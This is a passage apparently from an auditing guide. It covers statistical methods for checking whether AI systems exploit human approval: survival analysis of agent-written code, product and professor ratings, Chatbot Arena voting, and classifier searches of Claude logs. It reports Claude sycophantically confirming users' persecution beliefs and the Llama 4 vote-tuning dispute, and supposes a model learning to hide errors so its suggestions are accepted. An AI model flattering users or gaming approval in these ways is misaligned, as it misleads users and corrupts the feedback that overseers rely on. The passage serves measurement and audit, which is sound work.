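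Habit affects acceptance too. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers and projects that had accepted many before, and to appear in older versions of the editor. The company told the researchers that newer editors generally came with newer models, so the newer models may have done worse, or developers who put off updates may be less choosy. To separate these explanations, an auditor can compare the same developers' acceptance rates before and after an update.

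### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Researchers can study code merged into a project's main version much as medical researchers study patient survival. A line's survival is the time from the merge until a later commit changes or deletes it. Many lines are still unchanged when the records end, so researchers know only that those lines lasted at least that long.

Suppose a researcher follows 100 lines and counts the days from each line's own merge. On day 10, commits change 10 lines, so 90% survive. On day 20, the records end for 40 of the remaining lines, because the project merged them more recently. On day 30, commits change 10 of the 50 lines still under observation, so 80% of those survive. The estimated share that survives past day 30 is 90% × 80% = 72%. Counting the unchanged lines would give 80%, because it would treat the 40 lines whose records ended on day 20 as if they had survived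 past day 30.

This is the Kaplan–Meier method, and a plot of the result over time is a survival curve. In general,

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …,

with one factor for each time up to t at which any line changes. At each of those times, nᵢ is the number of lines that are unchanged and still under observation just beforehand, and dᵢ is the number that change.

The hazard is the rate at which surviving lines change at a given moment. A hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by another's. If commits change 8 of every 1,000 surviving AI-written lines on a given day, and 10 of every 1,000 surviving human-written lines, the hazard ratio is 0.8. A ratio below 1 means that the AI-written code lasts longer.

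If the hazard ratio stays constant, the surviving share of AI-written lines equals the surviving share of human lines raised to the power of that ratio. When 70% of human lines survive for six months, a ratio of 0.8 implies that about 75% of AI-written lines do, and a ratio of 1.5 implies about 59%. The ratio often changes over time, so a single figure is an average that can hide an early or late difference.

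### Studies that disagree

GitClear, which publishes industry reports on code changes, gave an early warning that AI-written code might not last. According to *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), GitClear analysed about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that two-week churn rose as AI coding assistants spread. This is a trend across many projects, and other changes in those years could have contributed to it.

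Rahman and colleagues studied coding agents, AI systems that can carry out a programming task and open a pull request with the result. They compared 1,470 merged pull requests from agents with 1,332 from people in the same set of open-source projects. When every pull request counted equally, agent code lasted longer than human code in the same project, with a hazard ratio of 0.83 (95% interval 0.75 to 0.93). When every line counted equally, the ratio was 0.91 (0.69 to 1.20), which is compatible with no difference.

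The study found no clear sign of extra churn in agent-written code within GitClear's two-week window. In that time, later commits changed 9.6% of human lines and 8.3% of lines from four agents that developers direct and review (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor and Claude Code). They changed 12.0% of lines from Devin, an agent to which developers delegate whole tasks, but Devin's hazard ratio did not differ significantly from 1 in any period.

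Most of the advantage for agent code appeared after about three months. This timing calls for caution because projects had merged the supervised agents' code later in the year than the human code, so the later months of follow-up fell in different seasons. When the researchers compared code from the same project and month, the hazard ratio for supervised agents was 0.96, with a wide interval of 0.74 to 1.24.

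Other studies have found that agent code survives for a shorter time than human code, about as long, or longer, depending on the agent. In their follow-up paper *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) summarise comparisons by Xia and Miller, Popescu and colleagues, Kraishan, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. They then apply an approximate version of each study's design to their own data.

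| Study | Original result | Similar design on the new data |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and Miller | Agent lines change at about the human rate (hazard ratio 1.11, not significant) | 0.92, not significant |
| Popescu and colleagues | Human commits keep all their new lines more often than commits from any of five agents | After three weeks, 91.7% of human lines survive, against 81.8% for Claude Code, 88.6% for Devin, 93.2% for Codex and 96.1% for Copilot |
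| Kraishan | Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor have less churn than humans, while Codex and Devin have about the same | Copilot and Codex have slightly less churn, and the others slightly more |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Agent pull requests are more likely to need a fix within 30 days (odds ratio 1.62) | 0.86, not significant, but counting any change instead of only fixes |

Several of these differences disappear when each agent's code is compared with human code from the same project. Using the design of Popescu and colleagues, only Copilot then differs from humans, and its code lasts longer than theirs. Using Kraishan's design, no agent differs. The finding by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues is the most relevant to defects because they counted verified fixes, but the new data can neither confirm nor contradict it.

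### The same code analysed 88 ways

The follow-up paper tests how much such results depend on the method. It uses 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests added to 215 repositories. Rahman and colleagues ran 88 analyses, 44 for Devin and 44 for the supervised agents, which varied in which lines they included, how they tracked them, what they counted as a change, and whether they gave equal weight to each line, each block of lines or each pull request. Half of the analyses compared agent code with human code pooled from all the repositories, and the other half compared it only with human code from the same repository.

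Some of these choices cause errors. One common method tracks a line by its number in the file, so inserting a line above it can look like a change to the line itself. In a manual check, only 36% of the changes it reported were real, while a method that follows a line as it moves was right 99% of the time.

Automatically generated files and copied-in third-party code also inflated the share of human lines that later commits changed. The share was 46.5% with them and 25.0% without them, mostly because projects regenerate such files in bulk.

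Other choices, such as how to weight the code, have no single right answer. Devin's hazard ratio across all repositories was 0.90 when equal weight went to each line, 1.19 when it went to each pull request and 1.56 when it went to each block of lines. Much of the gap comes from one pull request that contains 42% of Devin's lines. Later commits changed only 5% of those lines. Because this pull request dominates the line-weighted ratio, the ratio that weights pull requests equally is closer to describing what Devin usually contributes.

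The results for Devin depended even more on how the margin of error was calculated. Across repositories, Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses when every line was treated as independent. That number fell to 9 when lines from the same pull request could be correlated, and to 3 when lines from the same repository could be, an adjustment called clustering by repository.

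An invented example shows why clustering matters. Suppose 30 repositories each contain 1,000 AI-written lines. In 10 of them, the team runs a formatting tool that changes every line, and in the other 20 nobody changes anything, so a third of the lines have changed. If the 30,000 lines were independent, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. But there were only 30 separate decisions about whether to run the tool, so the real margin is about 17 points. Using the half-point margin would make a trivial difference between AI and human code look certain.

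Real repositories can differ almost as sharply. In one, later commits changed 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the lines from humans, while in another the figures were 73% and 1%. Devin's hazard ratio was 0.90, with a 95% interval of 0.88 to 0.91 when the analysis treated lines as independent and 0.43 to 1.89 when it accounted for clustering.

The researchers also shuffled the agent and human labels among the pull requests 500 times, which removes any real difference between the groups. With clustering by repository, about a third of the shuffles produced at least 3 "sooner" results. Even the 15 "sooner" results found by treating lines as independent were not very unusual, since about 9% of shuffles produced at least that many. The data are therefore not good evidence that Devin's code changes sooner.

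These results don't show that Devin's code lasts as long as human code, either. None of the 22 analyses within repositories found a difference once the researchers clustered the standard errors, but only 31 repositories contained both, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about threefold.

The result for supervised agents was steadier. Their code lasted significantly longer than human code in 13 of 22 analyses across repositories and 11 of 22 within them, with clustering by repository. When the labels were shuffled, that many significant results appeared in fewer than 1% of cases. Only one analysis found the opposite, and it tracked lines by number, which is unreliable. Most of the effect comes from Copilot, whose lines had a hazard ratio of 0.65 (0.46 to 0.95) in the 53 repositories that also had human code. However, the simplest comparison for the whole group, which weighted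 every line equally, was not significant.

### Why developers changed the code

An auditor looking for defects needs to know which changes were bug fixes. The traditional method is to search commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug", which takes little effort but is unreliable. One commit in the follow-up paper had a message that began with "fix", but it only changed the style of 128 lines of Devin's code so that they would pass an automatic check. Keyword rules labelled it a bug fix, while two of three language models labelled it an improvement to existing code.

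Rahman and colleagues compared keyword rules and language models with a person's labels for 618 commits. Agreement with the person, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.38 for the keyword rules and about 0.7 for the language models. Two people who labelled the same 100 commits reached 0.68, so the models did about as well as a second person. Only the keyword rules showed that developers changed Devin's code for different reasons than human code.

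The choice of labels can also reverse the direction of a published finding. Xia and Miller reported that agent code received more bug fixes than human code, with a hazard ratio of 1.49. On the new data, their design gave a ratio of 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models, though neither differed significantly from 1. Xia and Miller's own labeling rules may have been better, since they agreed closely with human labels on a sample of 100 commits.

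After correcting for the language models' mistakes, the researchers estimate that about 24% of the commits that changed the code were bug fixes, whether the code came from Devin, the supervised agents or humans. In the hand-labelled commits, bug fixes were more common for supervised agents' code than for human code (28% against 21%), but the gap was not significant after a correction for two comparisons. The language models' labels for the other commits showed no such gap.

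A quick rewrite can be ordinary work. When Devin changed its own merged code, half of those commits came within three days, which would worsen its score on a churn measure. The researchers read 20 of them and judged that 14 continued the original task or moved on to the next item in a series. Auditors should therefore read a sample of early changes before they treat churn as a sign of bad code.

### What surviving code leaves open

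Code can last because it is good, because nobody uses it, or because developers are afraid to change it, and the survival records look the same in all three cases. Logs or test tools that show which lines run can help identify unused code. To identify code that developers avoid, the auditor can ask the team or look for changes that work around a file instead of editing it. Some defects also surface only after the follow-up ends. In the data on agents, the follow-up lasted at least five months, which is long enough to reveal a failed build but perhaps not a subtle security flaw.

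Studies that follow code only after it is merged have a more basic limit for an audit of user feedback. They include only approved code, so they can't show why reviewers approved it. If reviewers merged agent code because it looked tidy, that tidiness might also discourage later rewrites, and the code would survive because of its appearance rather than its quality. Comparing merged agent code with merged human code shows whether their later outcomes differ, but not whether a model learned to write code that people accept too easily.

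This research mostly can't identify code that people accepted from a completion tool by pressing Tab. The dataset of pull requests identifies agents by clues such as account names, and a suggestion accepted in the editor usually leaves none, so the code can be counted as human. In a sample of 200 supposedly human pull requests, Rahman and colleagues estimate that 5.5% showed signs of AI use that the dataset had missed, and their method couldn't detect completions that left no trace. If tab-accepted code were especially fragile, counting it as human would make human code look worse and agent code look better by comparison.

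The student experiment measured both acceptance and a later result, but it followed each program for only an hour. A company could use its own records to follow code for longer, matching accepted text to the lines developers later commit and then tracing those lines to reverts, bug fixes and security reports. It should compare suggestions made to the same developers in the same repositories and cluster the standard errors by repository.

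Rejected suggestions never enter the code, so they have no later history. The company would therefore have to test both accepted and rejected suggestions to find out whether some feature of a suggestion makes developers more likely to accept it without improving the code. For example, a suggestion might hide an error message so that a broken program seems to work. Suppose developers accept 40% of faulty suggestions that hide an error and 25% of equally faulty ones that don't. The approval premium for hiding errors would be 15 percentage points, and later bug fixes would show how much harm the accepted faults did. If a model trained on acceptance then hid errors more often than an otherwise identical model, the company would have good evidence of exploitation.

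## Star ratings and community votes checked against measured quality

Researchers were comparing ratings with independent measures of quality long before people rated chatbots. They have checked shoppers' ratings of products against laboratory tests, students' ratings of professors against later exam results, and patients' ratings of doctors against death records. More recently, researchers have begun to run the same kind of check on websites where the public votes on chatbots' answers.

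### Amazon stars and laboratory tests

De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average Amazon ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. They covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, such as bike helmets and smoke alarms, where most buyers want roughly the same thing. The higher-rated of two products did better in the tests only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, according to CU Boulder's *Consumers' trust in online user ratings misplaced, says CU-Boulder study* (2016). When the ratings differed by more than one star, the figure was about 65%, according to The Conversation's *How to split the good from the bad in online reviews*. Ratings also failed to predict the resale prices of used products.

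Random noise can produce a weak link like this. Suppose a product's average rating would match its test score perfectly if every buyer rated it. Suppose also that these true averages vary little between products (a standard deviation of 0.1 stars), while individual ratings vary a lot (1.2 stars). With 20 ratings per product, the averages would put only 61% of pairs of products in the right order. With 200, they would put 78% in the right order. So if noise is the problem, agreement should improve a lot as ratings accumulate.

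In the Amazon data, the correlation was higher for products with more ratings. But Low (2016) reports in a blog summary that it was still weak for products with many similar ratings, which is hard to explain by noise. Low also reports negative correlations in about a third of the categories, but there were only about 11 products per category. With so few, chance would make the correlation negative in nearly 30% of categories even if the true correlation were 0.2 everywhere.

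Collecting more ratings doesn't remove a systematic bias. Among products with the same test score, buyers gave higher ratings to expensive ones and premium brands. Price and brand seem to raise ratings by themselves, although expensive products may also be better in ways the tests don't cover.

The journal published several replies. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising, partly because buyers differ and use products in different contexts. They also questioned whether the correlation matters, since shoppers consult several sources and gain more from sources that don't repeat each other. Simonson, in *Imperfect Progress*, objected to the purpose of the research and called its conclusions overstated. Kozinets thought the research covered only a small part of what consumers experience. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in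 *Star wars*, accepted Kozinets's point but maintained that objective performance matters and that consumers trust the stars more than they should. Köcher and Köcher (2018), in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, replicated the low correlation.

The critics have a point about the purpose of ratings, but stars are still not a good measure of how a product performs in tests. Auditors of chatbot feedback can expect the same dispute whenever experts grade answers for accuracy and users also care about brevity or tone.

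Differences in taste are a separate problem from noise. *Beyond the Stars* (Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto, 2025) reports a large online experiment comparing markets where buyers agreed on which product was better with markets where their preferences differed. Ratings helped buyers choose the better product and left them better off when they agreed. When preferences differed, ordinary ratings didn't help people find a product that suited them, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. This suggests that the average rating of a chatbot's answers is more informative for tax questions than for poems.

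The ERIM seminar abstract *On the Comparability of User-Generated Star Ratings* argues that people rate a product against what they expected from it, so an inferior product can get more stars than a better competitor. Users might similarly give an expensive chatbot a thumbs-down for an error they would forgive in a free one.

These findings don't depend on sellers influencing their ratings, but sellers can do so. The Conversation cites an estimate that about 16% of restaurant reviews on Yelp were suspicious or fake. Sellers can also influence honest reviewers. *Harvesting Ratings* examines new sellers who cut their prices to collect good ratings and then benefit from the reputation. Buyers may accurately rate value for money at the low price, but their ratings mislead later buyers who pay full price. The paper suggests displaying the price each reviewer paid.

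### Student evaluations and later courses

The US Air Force Academy assigns students at random to the professors who teach its compulsory courses. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used this to avoid the common problem that stronger students may choose better professors. They followed 10,534 students through courses taught by 421 faculty members. All sections of a course used the same syllabus and exams, and mathematics professors divided the marking by question, so a lenient professor could do little to raise their own students' marks.

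The researchers estimated each professor's effect on marks twice, first in the introductory course and then in later courses that built on it. Both the introductory and later courses were compulsory, so students who started badly couldn't drop the subject. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to lower those students' marks in the later ones. Student evaluations were positively correlated with a professor's effect on the introductory course and negatively correlated with the effect on later courses. The calculus professor who ranked last for later learning came sixth in student evaluations.

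That is only one professor, though, and the average pattern is weaker. Orzel stresses in the blog post *Faculty Evaluation Is Really Complicated* that the negative correlation between early and later results is small. In the 2008 version of their paper, Carrell and West called evaluations poor predictors of later marks, which seems the safer conclusion. The setting is also unusual, because professors saw the exams in advance and could teach to them. This may have made early marks and lasting knowledge conflict more than they do elsewhere.

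The evaluations were exploitable, but the study doesn't show that professors changed their teaching to please students. Less experienced instructors without a doctorate got better early results and worse later ones, but they may simply have been teaching the way they knew how, not responding to what the evaluations rewarded. The early exam marks were objective and came after the teaching, yet an auditor who used them as the quality measure would have wrongly concluded that students were good judges.

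### Patient satisfaction and deaths

The best-known comparison in medicine is an observational study, *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012). It used a US national survey of 51,946 adults, who answered questions such as how well their doctors listened and explained things. The researchers divided them into four groups by satisfaction. In the following year, the most satisfied group had 8.8% higher health spending and 12% higher odds of a hospital admission than the least satisfied group.

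The researchers could also check death records for 36,428 of the patients, over an average of 3.9 years. The most satisfied had a hazard ratio for death of 1.26 (95% interval 1.05 to 1.53), after adjustment for age, income, insurance, illness, earlier use of health care and other factors. One possible explanation is that doctors please patients by agreeing to tests and treatments that do no good and sometimes cause harm.

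The main objection is confounding by illness. Very sick people may depend on their doctors, feel grateful to them and die sooner whatever the doctors do. Fenton and colleagues replied that the most satisfied patients reported better health on average. When they excluded people with both poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases, the hazard ratio rose to 1.44.

A rough calculation shows how much unmeasured illness it would take to explain the finding. If a hidden condition tripled the risk of death and affected 20% of the most satisfied patients, it could produce the whole association only if it affected no more than about 6% of the least satisfied. A gap that large seems unlikely to remain after so many adjustments. But if the condition affected 17% of the least satisfied, the lower end of the interval would fall to 1, and a gap that small is plausible.

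Other objections concern timing and cause. Hays, in slides published by UCLA, notes that health care could have prevented only 21% of the deaths. More than half of the patients who started in the most satisfied group reported worse experiences a year later, and more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey. A commentary from The PCC cites studies that linked higher satisfaction to fewer deaths in hospital. *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), by several members of the original team, acknowledges that their earlier study included few deaths.

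The study is therefore weak evidence that pleasing patients raises their risk of death. It is better evidence that satisfaction can't substitute for health outcomes, because if satisfaction closely tracked good care, the most satisfied patients should have lived longer.

### How an early upvote changes later votes

On many websites, people see earlier ratings before they give their own. To measure how this influences them, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor randomly altered the votes shown on 101,281 comments on a news site over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Random assignment mattered because a popular comment's score could result from its quality or from lucky early votes.

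The abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* reports that a fake upvote made later upvotes 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because users corrected them. The effect's size varied by topic. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, points out that this makes ratings depend on their own history. Two equally good comments can end up with different scores, and adding voters may not close the gap.

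The experiment had no independent measure of quality, so it doesn't show how often bad comments beat good ones. It is also weak evidence about thumbs-up ratings in private chats, where users don't see anyone else's rating. It is more relevant to public lists that show how popular each custom chatbot or shared prompt is.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now just Arena, hides earlier votes and brand names from voters. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site picks two anonymous models to answer it. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

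The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, on the scale used for chess ratings. For two models with scores R, the predicted chance that voters prefer A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R(A) − R(B))/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the decisive votes between them. The formula places every model on a single scale of strength, so if A beats B by odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, A must beat C by 4 to 1. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tests this assumption on 1.8 million votes and disputes that it holds for similar models.

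A single ranking also can't represent voters who want different things. *SlopBench* (2026) cites work by Garbacea and colleagues, who fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 voters. On average, these personal rankings had a correlation of only 0.04 with the overall one. The correlation was 0.43 when the researchers calculated the personal rankings by another method, so the lower figure doesn't show that voters have nothing in common. One person's votes are a small, noisy sample, and the choice of method can affect a personal ranking more than the person's taste does.

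Voters may also change over time. Many models on the site are fixed versions, so a change in how people judge them must come from the voters or from the other models shown. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* uses this to argue that standards have risen. An auditor who sees a fixed model lose favour over a year shouldn't assume the company changed it.

### What style adjustment changes

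Because longer answers with more formatting tend to win, the site also offers scores adjusted for style. The method, which *Search Arena* (2025) uses too, is the regression that auditors use on preference data, with a strength r added for each model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Each z is a difference in style, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ is its weight.

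*SciArena* (2025), which describes a voting site for questions about scientific literature, lists the weight on answer length as 0.25 at Chatbot Arena, 0.33 at Search Arena and 0.14 at SciArena. If length is measured in standard deviations, a weight of 0.25 means that an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an equally strong model.

Suppose a talkative model always writes answers one unit longer than a terse rival's and wins 55% of the votes between them, which gives it a raw lead of 35 points. With the weight of 0.25, the adjusted model predicts that the talkative model would win only 49% of the time at equal length, putting it about 9 points behind on the same votes.

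Adjusting vote scores for style does not make them a measure of accuracy, and it may not bring the ranking closer to one based on accuracy. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) tests whether it does by comparing adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards. It uses about 137,000 decisive votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. Adjustment would help little if votes and tests disagree mainly for reasons other than style. It can also remove some real quality, since a list can make instructions easier to follow.

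Style adjustment can correct only for features that someone has measured. It doesn't remove the votes a model gains by agreeing with a user's mistaken view in two plain sentences.

### Comparing votes with correct answers

Arena voters have some advantages over Amazon's reviewers because they see both answers side by side and have no brand to be loyal to. But they usually vote before they have used the answer, like shoppers who rate a smoke alarm on the day it arrives. Votes should therefore track quality best when people can see at once whether an answer works, or already know enough to judge it.

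*Search Arena* found that people comparing chatbots that can search the web tended to prefer answers with more citations, whether or not the cited sources supported the claims. *SciArena* found that its voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. SciArena's voters probably know more about the sources and have more reason to check them, which may explain the difference. But the sites differ in other ways, and neither paper assigned the same questions to experts and novices.

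A cruder check is to compare each model's vote score with its score on a standard test, but a small arena has few models to compare. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an arena that ran for four days at a conference in San Francisco and online. In its first stage, 1,291 of 1,685 votes passed checks that included whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. Its second stage covered ten models, plus one carried over from the first.

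If the vote scores of ten models had a correlation of 0.7 with their scores on a mathematics test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.9. The votes could therefore be an almost useless guide to mathematical ability or a very good one. An auditor who wants to know whether voters can judge mathematics would do better to grade the answers they voted on, which also avoids comparing votes on one set of questions with test scores on another.

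Two teams have had people recheck arena votes. *Search Arena* reports that three experts judged 100 pairs of answers and agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties. Surge AI, a company with a commercial interest in the debate, reviewed 500 votes from the main arena and disagreed with 52%. In one case, voters preferred an answer that wrongly said a 9-inch round cake pan was equal in size to a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular pan has an area of 117.

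Many votes are about matters of taste, and Surge AI's staff were applying their own, so the 52% isn't an error rate. The experts' 68% agreement has the same weakness, and *Search Arena* explicitly does not treat the preferred answer as the correct one. An audit can measure how often voters reward mistakes only on questions with checkable answers.

### Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing

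Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that billions of dollars of investment were being judged on arena scores. That gives companies a reason to make models that win votes, whatever else the models do.

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high position in the arena. That position came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked much lower when the site tested it, and the site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. 404 Media reported that critics accused the company of gaming benchmarks. Surge AI describes a response from Maverick that used bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer the user's simple question.

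The episode is closer to evidence of adaptation than a weak correlation is, because two versions of one model fared very differently with voters and a company had tuned one of them for conversation. It does not show that the tuned version was less accurate than its votes would suggest. Showing that would require grading both versions for correctness on the same prompts and knowing how their training differed.

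Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few preferred companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they chose. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered their own variants on the real site and found that entering several gave an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

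Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's factual claims. In *Our response*, they argued that the bias from picking the highest-scoring model vanishes quickly as new users vote. They also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models at once, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had received 2,000 votes after release.

Whether fresh votes solve the problem depends on why the chosen variant won. Suppose a company enters ten identical models and each gets 2,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents. Each score then has a standard error of about 8 points, so the top scorer will be rated about 12 points too high on average. With 300 votes each, it will be rated about 31 points too high. Fresh votes remove this advantage because it came from luck.

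But if the ten variants really differ in how well they please voters, the winner will keep most of its lead. Unless the variants got very few votes, most of a 100-point gain would have to come from these differences. The operators' argument addresses the complaint that companies publish lucky scores, but not the complaint that repeated private testing lets a company find the version with the most vote-winning habits.

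An auditor with access to the unreleased variants could check whether the published variant led by luck or because voters prefer its answers. The auditor would collect new votes for it and for a few randomly chosen rejected variants, and have experts grade the same answers without seeing the votes. If the published variant's lead disappears, the original lead was probably luck. If the lead remains and its answers are also more often correct, testing picked a better model. If the lead remains but its answers are no more accurate, the graders should look for what else the voters liked, starting with length and agreement with the user.

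## Searching private conversation logs for sycophancy and corrections

Most of the conversations people have with chatbots about their marriages, symptoms and debts never get a rating or a public vote, so an auditor has to search the logs to find out how often the chatbot gives in to the user. A company can't reasonably have staff read millions of private conversations, but it can have a language model read them and report only totals and summaries.

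### Grouping conversations without reading them

Anthropic's tool for searching private conversation logs is Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) compare it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. For each conversation, a model writes a short description of one attribute, such as the user's request, and is instructed to leave out personal details. An auditor could instead ask it to describe how the chatbot responded to criticism.

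Software then converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and uses these to group the descriptions. A model summarises each group. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum. Finally, another model scores the privacy of each summary from 1 (contains names or locations) to 5 (contains only general details).

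These protections also remove things an auditor might want to see. Suppose a chatbot talks users out of taking prescribed medicine in one conversation in 5,000. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 20 cases, too few for a group of 50. A sample of a million would contain about 200, which could form a group if their descriptions were similar enough. A single disastrous conversation would not form a group in a sample of any size.

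An audit that treats each conversation separately misses what happens between them. If someone gets bad advice on Monday and complains about it in a new chat on Friday, the auditor can't link the two conversations. The auditor also can't match the advice to a later outcome, such as a divorce or a hospital visit.

Outsiders can't compare the summaries with the conversations, and the company's own researchers can do so only in part. In an earlier study of Claude conversations, Anthropic had people check the results only for conversations that users had chosen to share, for instance by submitting feedback. These checks matter because the summaries contain mistakes. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study that used Clio, reports that during development the summaries were not always faithful to the transcripts.

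### Why rare behaviour is hard to count

To count a behaviour, an auditor gives a language model instructions for recognising it and has the model classify every conversation. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it does not flag.

Suppose serious sycophancy occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the classifier has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity. In 100,000 conversations, it would correctly flag about 90 of the 100 sycophantic ones and wrongly flag about 100 others, so slightly more than half of the flagged conversations would be false positives.

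| | Sycophantic | Not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 100 | 190 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 99,800 | 99,810 |
| **Total** | **100** | **99,900** | **100,000** |

Only 90 of the 190 flags, or 47%, are right. If 10% of the conversations were sycophantic, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right. So an auditor can't assume a classifier that did well on one topic, or on a test set full of sycophantic examples, will do well on ordinary traffic.

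The classifier flags 0.19% of conversations, almost twice the true rate. If the auditor knows how often it makes each kind of mistake, they can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (sensitivity − f),

where f is the false positive rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Here the formula gives (0.19% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.1%. But if f were really 0.15%, the true rate would be only 0.04%. Measuring f that precisely takes a lot of reading. If people check 3,000 harmless conversations and find no false flags, f could still be as high as 0.1%.

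Checking the flagged conversations is more efficient. In a million conversations, the classifier would flag about 1,900. If people read a random 200 of those and confirm 95, the auditor can estimate that 47.5% of the flags are right (95% interval about 41% to 54%). By that estimate, the classifier has caught real cases in about 0.09% of all conversations.

Missed cases are harder to find. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would probably contain none, but that result would be compatible with missed cases in up to 0.3% of unflagged conversations, three times the true rate of sycophancy. It helps to read more of the conversations that the classifier nearly flagged and then weight the results, as with preference pairs. Cases that the classifier scored very low will probably stay hidden.

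All of these checks require someone to read conversations, and the company may have permission to read only the ones users shared. The classifier may make different mistakes on conversations that users didn't share. An auditor can also test the classifier on public logs such as WildChat, although those users differ from the company's own.

False flags can also hide a link between sycophancy and user approval. Suppose users approve of 90% of sycophantic conversations and 80% of the others. If only 47% of flags are correct, and users approve of wrongly flagged conversations at the same 80% rate, the approval rate for flagged conversations will be about 85%. The gap will then look like 5 percentage points instead of 10. But if the classifier tends to mistake users' happiness for a sign of sycophancy, the gap could look larger than it is.

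### A week of Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?*, by two Anthropic researchers and two from outside the company, covers 1,499,397 Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They counted the potential to distort beliefs as severe if, for example, Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. They counted the potential to distort value judgements or actions as severe if the user systematically left moral questions or many decisions to Claude. They measured potential because they usually couldn't see whether any harm followed.

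A small model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as most coding help, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each one from none to severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for all conversations, including those screened out.

| Potential to distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
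| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates varied widely by topic. The paper reports moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, though Anthropic's description of the same chart gives about 9.5%. The rate for software development was below 1%.

Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by sycophantically validating what they already thought, and rarely by inventing things outright. In one group of conversations, Claude used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse users' claims that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. The ranking of causes is approximate because a model derived it from 132 group summaries rather than the 7,200 underlying conversations.

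A reader of the LessWrong post *disempowerment patterns in real world ai usage* objected that false positives alone might exceed rates this low. The screening partly addresses this objection. The severe rate for beliefs corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, which is 0.076% of the total but 1% of those that passed the screen. For all of these to be false positives, Opus 4.5 would have had to wrongly rate about 1 in 100 screened conversations as severe.

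The tests were too small to rule out a false positive rate of 1%. One person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 matched 74% of these ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%. Even if it had never wrongly called one of the 50 conversations severe, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 6%.

Mistakes between neighbouring levels could also inflate the severe rates. Moderate potential to distort beliefs was about five times as common as severe potential, so if Opus 4.5 had rated one in ten moderate cases as severe, those cases could account for about half of the severe figure. In a test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screen also removed 12% of those in which Opus 4.5 found moderate or severe potential. The severe rates are therefore best treated as rough orders of magnitude, and the paper warns against reading them as precise.

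The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%), but none of distorted value judgements. The intervals are narrow because they account only for sampling error, not for the classifier's mistakes. The researchers suggest that these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot. That seems likely, but false positives would inflate the rates.

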